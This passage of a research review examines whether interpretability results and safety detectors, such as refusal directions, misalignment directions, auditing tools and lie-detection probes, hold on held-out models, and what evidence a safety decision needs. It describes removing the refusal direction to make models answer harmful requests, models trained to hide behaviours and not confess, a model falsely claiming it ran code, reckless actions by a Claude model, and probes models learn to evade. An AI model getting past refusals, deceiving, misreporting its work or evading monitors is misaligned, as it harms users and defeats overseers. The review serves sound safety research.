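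| 45% | 42% | The match comes mostly from the architecture or the method |

A result like the second row needs one more check, because fixed settings can give consistent answers even when they suit one model better than the other. The researcher should repeat the comparison with a different, equally defensible search method and metric. If the difference between the models disappears, the first result depended on the method. If it remains, the models probably differ, and ablating the matched components in each would show whether the difference affects how they perform the task.

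## Do safety-related findings and detection methods work on models they were not developed on?

Safety researchers need to test separately whether a mechanism found in one model, such as the one behind refusing harmful requests, also exists in a held-out model, and whether a detection method, such as a lie detector, is still accurate there. The method can fail even if the mechanism is present.

Many detection methods are probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Researchers usually train a new probe for each model using the same procedure, because the activation spaces of separately trained models have different axes. A good result then shows that the procedure works on the new model, but not that the two models represent a concept such as lying in the same way.

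### Refusal in different chat models

The refusal direction is the safety-related mechanism that researchers have checked in the most models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They followed the same steps in each model:

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtract the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. Doing this at every layer and at several token positions gives a list of candidate directions.
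2. Test the candidates on further instructions and keep the one that controls refusal best. Call it *r*, scaled to length 1.
3. Remove it from every activation *x*, which leaves *x* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*x*), and try 100 new harmful instructions.

Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga. Armstrong and colleagues later checked the method and found that it worked in 10 of 11 cases. Together, these results are strong evidence that the method finds a direction that controls refusal in most chat models of this kind.

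The size of the effect can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Qwen 7B's weights, harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time, up from 7%. After the same edit to Llama-2 70B, they succeeded only 4% of the time with the model's default system prompt, but 63% without it. Someone who tested only with the default prompt might have concluded that the finding doesn't hold in Llama-2 70B.

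GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, is also a clear exception. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried three directions in this model. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and the direction from the end of the reasoning reversed none. The third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Reasoning may be the cause, since the 13 earlier models were ordinary chat models, but a single exception can't establish that.

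Even where the recipe works, refusal may involve more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering with any of them had similar effects. An SAE analysis suggested that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of latents and that each also uses some of its own. The claim that most chat models have a direction that controls refusal is therefore better supported than the claim that all refusal depends on one direction.

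### Emergent misalignment in three fine-tunes

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. One was trained on harmful medical advice, one on reckless financial tips and one on dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

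For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction from its activations on 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 in that direction. Of the 368 heads in earlier layers, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average.

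To test whether these heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
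| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The causal evidence is good for finance and sports but weaker for medicine, where random replacement also had some effect. All the percentages come from 16 answers to each of only nine prompts. The researchers also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for bad answers.

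The three fine-tunes are different model instances, but they aren't independent tests of whether language models share this mechanism. All three started from the same base model's trained parameters, which the training method, LoRA, froze while learning a small adjustment to add to them. If a few heads in the base model were already well placed to change the character of its answers, each fine-tune could have used those same heads. Head numbers correspond across the fine-tunes only because they share a base model. The runs also used the same optimizer seed, and all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical fine-tune generated.

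For a claim about language models in general, the sample is therefore one base model. By the formula used earlier for results without exceptions, up to 95% of base models could lack the shared heads. Treating the three fine-tunes as independent models would wrongly lower that figure to 63%. The result is still useful to someone who monitors many fine-tunes of one base model, because it suggests that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets can act through the same heads.

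### Misalignment directions in four families

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared separately trained base models. Syed fine-tuned small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then counted how many answers to 115 non-coding prompts contained code. The count was 4 in every family before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

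In each family, Syed computed a direction from the difference between the fine-tuned model's average activation and the original's. Subtracting this direction while the model ran reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect in three families, but the result for Gemma depended on which random direction Syed used.

Syed then used a linear map to translate each direction into the other families' activations. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the count by between 13 and 46 answers, but in all six, a random or perpendicular direction achieved at least half the reduction. The recipe worked within each family, but there is no good evidence that one family's direction had a specific effect in another.

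Unwanted code is also a narrow measure of misalignment. Syed reports that one control, fine-tuning Qwen on secure code, produced an effect of exactly zero. This is suspicious because almost any fine-tuning should shift activations slightly, so someone should repeat the control before relying on it.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend heavily on the choice of test questions, because evaluations have typically used about 50 or fewer, sometimes under ten. The paper compares eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets under a single procedure to reduce this problem.

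A detector can also disagree with the behavioural test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE latent for a "toxic persona" that perfectly separated misaligned fine-tunes from the others. The latent was also more active in a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The latent may have detected a problem that the test missed or given a false alarm, and only separate evidence about that model's behaviour could show which.

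### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much the results of detection tests on model organisms depend on how researchers trained the organisms. They built 61 organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

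They planted the quirks with three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, and pairs of better and worse answers, which they used for direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used each kind with and without unrelated data mixed in, which made six methods. For a seventh, they worked the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, to imitate a behaviour that a model might pick up during normal development.

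A quirk that appears more often may be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. Nearly all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the rate for the organism trained by the seventh method. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average, compared with 0.02% for models without a planted quirk.

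The researchers also made 96 student models, each of which learned a quirk by imitating a teacher model's answers. Most of the teachers were organisms from the suite, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, and the researchers tried to make the two show the quirk equally often.

The main detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second language model read the descriptions and guessed the quirk without having been told what it was.

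| Model tested | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Organisms trained by the seventh method | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained by DPO | 5.6% |

The researchers found that very few guesses about one quirk matched the descriptions of the others, so false matches can't explain these figures. The students were compared with trained organisms that have the same base model, so the change of base model can't explain the students' lower average either. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unusual style that makes organisms easy to detect, and that students avoid this style by learning from their teachers' more natural answers.

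They tested the effect of data order by training the cake organisms on the same data in three different orders. The results hardly changed, but most methods were poor at detecting the cake quirk, which left little room for variation. All the runs started from the same base weights, so the experiment didn't test retrained copies of the base model.

The effect of changing the base model depended on the quirk. For the Italian food quirk, the model organisms that were easiest to detect in OLMo were largely the easiest in Gemma too. This was not true for the cake quirk, and the submarine results were mixed. Changing how the researchers generated the training data also affected detection, even when the quirk appeared equally often.

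Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Detection generally worked better when the method could compare an organism with the model it came from, but an auditor may not have that model.

These results come from small models with harmless quirks, so the percentages probably don't apply to large models with dangerous behaviours. But the results show that a detection rate measured on models trained with one method can be far too high for models trained with another, even if the models behave alike.

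### Auditing tools and held-out organisms

An auditing game tests whether an investigator can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. In one game with human teams, three of the four teams found a hidden objective. In another, the models' text alone wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed. Human teams can't repeat a game after learning the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent.

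Their benchmark has 56 organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, in four ways. Each organism learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents. The researchers then trained it not to confess, using either ordinary fine-tuning or a stronger method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. The agent investigated each organism 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

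With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many text fragments for the organism to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped only with some organisms:

| How the organism learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change with activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
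| Conversations | Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Sheshadri and colleagues see this as evidence that results on easier organisms don't carry over to harder ones. But the tools may have done better on the two groups trained with ordinary fine-tuning not to confess partly because the researchers had tuned them there. All 12 organisms used to develop the tools came from those two groups, and the reported results include them. Reporting those 12 separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

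Finding relevant evidence also didn't always lead the auditing agent to the right conclusion. For one model organism that cheated on programming tests, an SAE identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to work out the behaviour.

The researchers also released versions of the model organisms based on Qwen 3 14B, but ran their main audits only on Llama. AuditBench therefore tests tools on new behaviours and training methods, but does not show whether the tools work on another base model.

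### What makes an organism realistic

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether an organism shows the planted behaviour. They propose three criteria:

- The behaviour appears when its trigger is present and stays away when the trigger is absent.
- The organism keeps the knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from.
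- Its written reasoning and activations don't give the behaviour away through artificial traces.

Many published organisms may fail the second and third. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 organisms from the Pando suite, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The organisms kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the lost performance.

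They also built organisms with medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. From these experiments they recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, and advise against routinely mixing in general chat data, which made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Their last recommendation is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *q W*(organism)

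In one organism biased by patients' age, the bias stayed about as strong when *q* was 0.8, while medical accuracy and natural reasoning improved. When *q* was 0.6 or lower, the bias was too weak to meet the study's threshold.

These criteria may partly explain the variation that Szablewski and colleagues found. In 19 of those organisms, the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into likely next tokens, revealed more about the quirk when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). But there were three different quirks among the 19 organisms, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between quirks. The medical organisms showed no consistent pattern. A similar readout revealed less about gender bias in organisms that conversed better, but more about racial bias in those with better medical accuracy.

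Similarity to the original model is also only a guess at what makes a model organism realistic. A model that became deceptive during its main training might differ in many ways from an honest version, which nobody would have for comparison. Since meeting the criteria doesn't make a model organism realistic, they are best used to rule out damaged ones.

### Lie detectors on new models

Lie detectors have had mixed results on new models. Researchers often measure them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

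*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a lie-detection method that an earlier study had developed on two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the difference between its average activations in the two kinds of role gives a direction for detecting lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, this direction scored 0.148 on a dataset of hazardous questions, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Most of the lies in this dataset are false claims not to know the answer.

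Al Zami and colleagues added new characters, some of whom pretend not to know things, and rebuilt the direction in four models. It separated lies from honest answers better than probes trained on a single dataset did in Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but failed in Qwen. Even where it worked, it may not have detected lying. On the hazardous questions, checking only whether Llama's answer denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. When lies and honest denials used the same words, the main role-play directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen.

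A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds to flag only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies in any model. Their main detector would have come 16th of 30 in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, a contest that ranked lie detectors on ten held-out datasets. EleutherAI, which took part, reports that 19 teams competed over a month in July 2026.

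Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran the broadest test across models. They retrained three detectors for each of 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and also tested a language model that judged the models' written reasoning. When prompts told the models to lie, all four methods tended to work better on more capable models.

They then tested 13 organisms trained to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which 0.5 is chance:

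| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues retrained all three detectors for every organism, so the drop can't come from applying an old detector to a new model. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain it either, because the first and third detectors also performed poorly when the original model was instructed to hide the user's gender. The second still scored 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The judge that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

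The same study found an error in the threshold code of earlier work on deception probes. In the replication, correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%, with 1% of honest answers flagged. Comparing any new model with the uncorrected figure would have made its lies look much harder to detect than they were.

Results on other organisms look better, though one probe added little to asking the organism directly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight organisms with hidden goals and reports a median AUROC of 0.91, although probes scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on the organism that underperformed at maths. One probe caught a median of 40% of lies while flagging 2% of honest answers. Asking the organism whether it had answered truthfully caught 39%. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, a detector with the probe's rates would catch 40 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers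 and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one model family detected lies in another, and that a probe trained on English lies worked perfectly in four other languages. The researchers added filler to the honest prompts to rule out prompt length as an explanation. But prompts asking for a lie also differ in meaning from those asking for the truth, so the probes may partly detect the request rather than the lie. Testing them on lies the model was not asked to tell would help rule this out.

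Some studies test new kinds of lie instead of new models. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Failure on new lies in the same model is reason to doubt that the method would work on other models, but it doesn't measure how well the method transfers to them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) acknowledges that it repeated only one of its experiments on a second model.

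### Are planted behaviours good enough?

A good reason to keep using model organisms is that calculating a detection rate requires knowing the right answers, which planted behaviours provide. Behaviours that arise without planting can be more realistic but harder to label. For example, Hopkins and colleagues studied models that lied under pressure without being trained to lie, and a more careful review changed about 25% of the labels.

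It isn't always certain whether a model organism is lying, either. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. By their definition, a model that has only learned to repeat a false statement isn't lying, so a lie detector that doesn't flag it may be right. Their own organisms avoid this problem because their reasoning reveals what they believe, but a dangerous model's reasoning might not.

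A method that fails on a model organism might still work on a more natural model. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that damage from fine-tuning can make a quirk harder to read with the logit lens, so a method could fail because the organism was damaged. Failure on an organism may therefore not be more informative than success, even though planted behaviours are usually thought to be easier to find than natural ones.

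Emergent misalignment is less artificial than a planted quirk, because researchers choose the narrow training data but include no examples of the broader misbehaviour that results. Refusal is less artificial still, because developers train it into real products and anyone can check whether a model refuses. A method that also works on these cases has better support than one tested only on planted quirks, though neither case involves a model trying to hide what it does.

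## What should be shown before a mechanism informs a safety decision?

Developers already use interpretability results when they judge whether a model is safe, usually as one item among many. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features lead to an output) in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In a risk report that month, it included exploratory interpretability work under its claim that the model couldn't undermine that kind of assessment.

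By June, Anthropic had drawn more specific conclusions from its interpretability analyses. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and Anthropic reported that the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model), gives a fuller account. It describes a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activation at a single token into a description in words. A Claude-based investigator used the NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. The investigator worked mostly on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

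In one session, the model could not run code but claimed that one version of a game program had won decisively "in my runs". The NLA's descriptions at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session". In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the descriptions referred to scoring and reward models, although nobody had mentioned a test. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment.

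The first readout is easier to check because the session had no code tools, so the claim must have been false. That doesn't prove the model was aware that it was false. The second readout has only indirect support, since the possibility that the scenario was a role-play came up briefly in the model's written reasoning much later in the conversation.

Anthropic had used the same pipeline on Claude Opus 5, and it describes the new findings as consistent with those from earlier models. This consistency doesn't establish that the findings are correct, because nobody knew the earlier models' hidden motives either. The card's account of the analysis doesn't describe a trial on a model with a known secret, though it refers to a separate paper on NLAs that may contain one.

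All the activations came from an early snapshot that Anthropic saved before training ended, so applying the findings to the released model is an extrapolation, though a fairly short one. Attention heads in Pythia-160M changed function during a single training run, so the findings won't necessarily carry over.

Anthropic has also run causal tests on a model it was about to assess, Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it published in April. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company searched the model's activations for unspoken signs that the model had noticed a test, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

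OpenAI gives interpretability less prominence. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as the company's approaches, but doesn't list interpretability separately.

### A risk case that depends on other models

The question of held-out models also arises in arguments that don't involve circuits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular training the new models received, and the alignment assessment.

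The first two reasons assume that lessons from other models apply to the new ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is also a reason to be careful when a circuit has been found only in small models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the independent evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the risk report, so their review isn't an independent test of any interpretability method. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

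Interpretability findings also don't seem to have determined the overall risk rating. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence about behaviour.

### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant passages from the Act as amended in 2026. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

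Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source of such evidence", but the quoted passages don't mention circuits or require a test on a second model. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic without finding a circuit.

The documentation duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. General-purpose models such as Claude come under separate rules, and Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the Act's code of practice for these models.

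### Does a decision about one model need replication?

Bali and colleagues call the robustness of circuits across retrained models an "essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems that people can't check directly. They are especially concerned about fields such as finance, nuclear power and healthcare, where a single failure could do serious harm.

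The opposing view is that a safety decision usually concerns one deployed model. A hospital that uses a model for diagnosis doesn't use retrained copies of it, so it may not matter to the hospital whether those copies have the same circuit. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding fits this view. For them, someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals with the network. Knowledge of a circuit that exists in only one model could meet this definition.

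The second view seems right on the narrow question of what the deployed model does. Even if a circuit appeared in 50 retrained copies, the deployed model might be an exception, so researchers would still have to examine it. If they have examined it and the causal evidence is good, evidence from the copies adds little.

Causal evidence comes from a method, and researchers can't measure that method's error rate on a model whose true mechanism they don't know. They need to test the method on other models, preferably ones whose mechanisms they do know. The deployed model also changes. Anyone who relies on an old finding after an update is claiming that it holds in more than one model.

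Mahale proposes another kind of replication, arguing that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The filability criterion therefore requires most defensible analyses of a model to agree. A company can apply it without retraining the model.

Trott concedes that generalisability doesn't matter if interpretability is only the study of individual models, but he argues that the field seems to have a wider aim, since researchers talk of finding universal circuits. Many researchers do have that aim, but it doesn't follow that a safety team needs findings that generalise.

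Trott argues that even if automated tools mapped the circuits of every new model, explaining what makes two models similar would itself be a sign of scientific progress, and researchers would need a shared vocabulary to make sense of the data. He would eventually like a kind of family tree that predicts which pairs of models have similar mechanisms.

This argument assumes that the automated tools get the circuits right.

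### How reliable is an automated analyst?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested how well an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 could work out what each component does in six published circuits, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B. The agent was given the components and could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens, patch activations and write its own test prompts. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

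The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and had to explain them in one attempt, also produced explanations that agreed fairly well. Being able to design experiments didn't consistently improve the results by this measure.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the measure. Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by layer and number, and their functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so the problem would have been easy to miss.

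To find out how far the agent relied on memory, they corrupted the results that its tools returned:

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result

Scrambling the evidence reduced accuracy substantially once α passed 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent was drawing on memory or because it could still recover the pattern from noisy data.

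An agent's memory of published findings is a particular danger when it compares models. An agent that knows the published account of GPT-2 small might describe a held-out model in the same terms. The two models would then appear to share a circuit partly because the agent expected them to.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete, and an evaluation based on them then penalises an agent for a correct answer. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 examples from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

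They propose a test that doesn't need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it writes (OV), and measured how far the predictions moved:

distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

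The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the predictions don't change. The agent had sorted the attention heads into groups with similar functions. A score from −1 to 1 measured whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28.

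Better scores tended to go with closer agreement with the published groups on four of the five tasks tested, but not on IOI in Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. The test can show that a group belongs together, but the agent could still describe that group incorrectly.

Automation therefore reduces the work of examining a deployed model, but developers still need held-out models. A developer who relies on an automated analyst needs to know how often it is wrong, and can measure this only by testing it on models whose mechanisms are known and don't appear in its training data.

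### Matching the test to the claim

No standard yet sets out what should be shown before a mechanism informs a safety decision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing safety claims, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

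The scheme below is a synthesis of the evidence on circuits, features and detectors. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism drives a behaviour in the deployed model | Causal tests on that model, with matched-random controls and held-out inputs | The same mechanism in similar models |
| Models of a certain class have the mechanism | A representative sample of that class | More prompts for one model |
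| The method finds what it is supposed to find | Held-out models with known answers, error rates and settings fixed beforehand | Convincing examples from the model under review |

Researchers should test a claim about a deployed model on its final weights, with the system prompt that users will encounter. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B had little effect with the default system prompt and a large effect without it. Trott suggests that the definition of a model instance could be extended to include the prompt, which would make Llama-2 70B with the system prompt and without it two different instances.

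Held-out inputs can't rule out rare behaviour. Anthropic considers a model that misbehaves too rarely for a small evaluation to catch, but often enough to do so a few times in a large deployment. To test whether models can take an action at a low rate, the company asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the models had to find their own source of randomness, none took the action in 4,000 samples.

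That is reassuring about this strategy, but 4,000 samples can't rule out a behaviour that occurs in 0.07% of cases, or about 700 times in a million uses. Interpretability is attractive here because it might reveal a mechanism even when the behaviour doesn't appear. But if the behaviour never appears during testing, researchers can't use ablation to confirm that the mechanism causes it.

Testing one model from each of ten developers is a better check on a claim about chat models in general than testing ten retrained copies of one model, although the developers may have used similar data and methods.

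Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step in reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into parts, describe what the parts do and then test the descriptions. Before trusting a method, they also need to validate it on models that have the property it is meant to detect and on models that don't. Without models that lack the property, they can't calculate a false-positive rate, and a detector that flags every model would look perfect.

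Researchers also have to fix the settings before they see the held-out results. Varied model organisms are important, as varied base models are, because methods that detect behaviours planted in one way can miss the same behaviours planted in another.

### How many models are enough?

By the formula used earlier, a researcher who finds a mechanism in all nine retrained copies of a Pythia model can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that up to 28% of such copies lack it. To find the number of successes *n* that would bring the limit down to a chosen share *p*, the researcher can solve (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05:

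*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the researcher needs to test 59 copies and find no exceptions. For *p* = 1%, the researcher needs 299 copies. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each small architecture, and even if none were an exception, the upper limit on *p* would be 5.8%.

The claim that at least 95% of copies have the mechanism can survive a few exceptions if the sample is larger:

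| Copies found without the mechanism | Total copies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

The researcher has to choose the total in advance. Adding copies until the result passes would make a false pass more likely than 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the copies are independent random draws from the population the claim describes. Three fine-tunes of one base model don't count as three base models. Researchers can use runs that share a data order to test whether a finding holds across different initial weights, but not across different data orders. If they discard training runs that performed badly, the limit applies only to runs that would have survived the same selection.

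Errors in identifying the mechanism weaken the result further. Let *f* be the chance that the criterion wrongly passes a copy without the mechanism. A copy then passes with a probability of at most 1 − *p*(1 − *f*), and the limit becomes

*p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / (1 − *f*)

With nine passes, the limit rises from 28% to 31% if *f* is 10%, and to 57% if *f* is 50%. A loose matching rule can add as much uncertainty as a shortage of models, and it is usually much easier to fix. One way to estimate *f* is to run the criterion on untrained networks, though a trained network without the mechanism might pass more often.

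Nobody is likely to train 59 copies of a frontier model to test a circuit, so claims about all possible training runs will remain weak for models of that size. A developer would do better to make claims about the model it has.

### An example: a probe as a release check

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe to decide whether to release a new model. When the model reports that it has completed a task, the probe reads the model's activations and flags the report if they suggest that the model represents the report as false. The developer will hold back the model if the probe flags more than a set share of these reports.

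1. The developer fixes the procedure, including the layer, the training examples, the threshold for a flag and the share of flags that blocks a release. It retrains the probe for every model in the same way.
2. Another team applies the procedure to held-out models, some of which make false reports knowingly and some of which don't. These should come from several base models and training methods.
3. The developer tests the probe on the final version of the new model, using tasks whose records show whether the work was done.
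4. If the developer claims that the probe reads something that causes false reports, it also removes or adds that direction and compares the effect with that of random directions.

In the second step, the developer has to count independent test cases. Suppose the procedure correctly flags all of 12 dishonest models made from four base models. If the 12 are independent, the procedure could miss up to 22% of dishonest models. But if success depends mostly on the base model, the sample size is four, and the procedure could fail on up to 53% of base models.

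Records are useful in the third step because they can show that a report is false without inferring what the model was thinking. In a session without code tools, for example, any claim to have run code is false. But a false report may be an honest mistake, so the test also needs examples of honest mistakes to check that the probe is detecting lies rather than errors in general. If the probe raises no false alarms on 299 honest reports from unrelated tasks, the developer can estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. Testing it on 299 rewordings of one task would provide much weaker evidence.

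The fourth step depends on how the developer intends to use the probe. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A correlation that holds on new inputs may be enough for an alarm that prompts people to investigate, but it isn't enough if the developer plans to make the model honest by removing the direction.

The check also becomes less reliable if the developer trains against it. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, includes "probes a model learns to slip" among the weaknesses of current safety measurements. Using the check to choose between checkpoints has a similar effect. If each dishonest checkpoint had a 35% chance of passing and the results were independent, a developer who tested five would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that passed.

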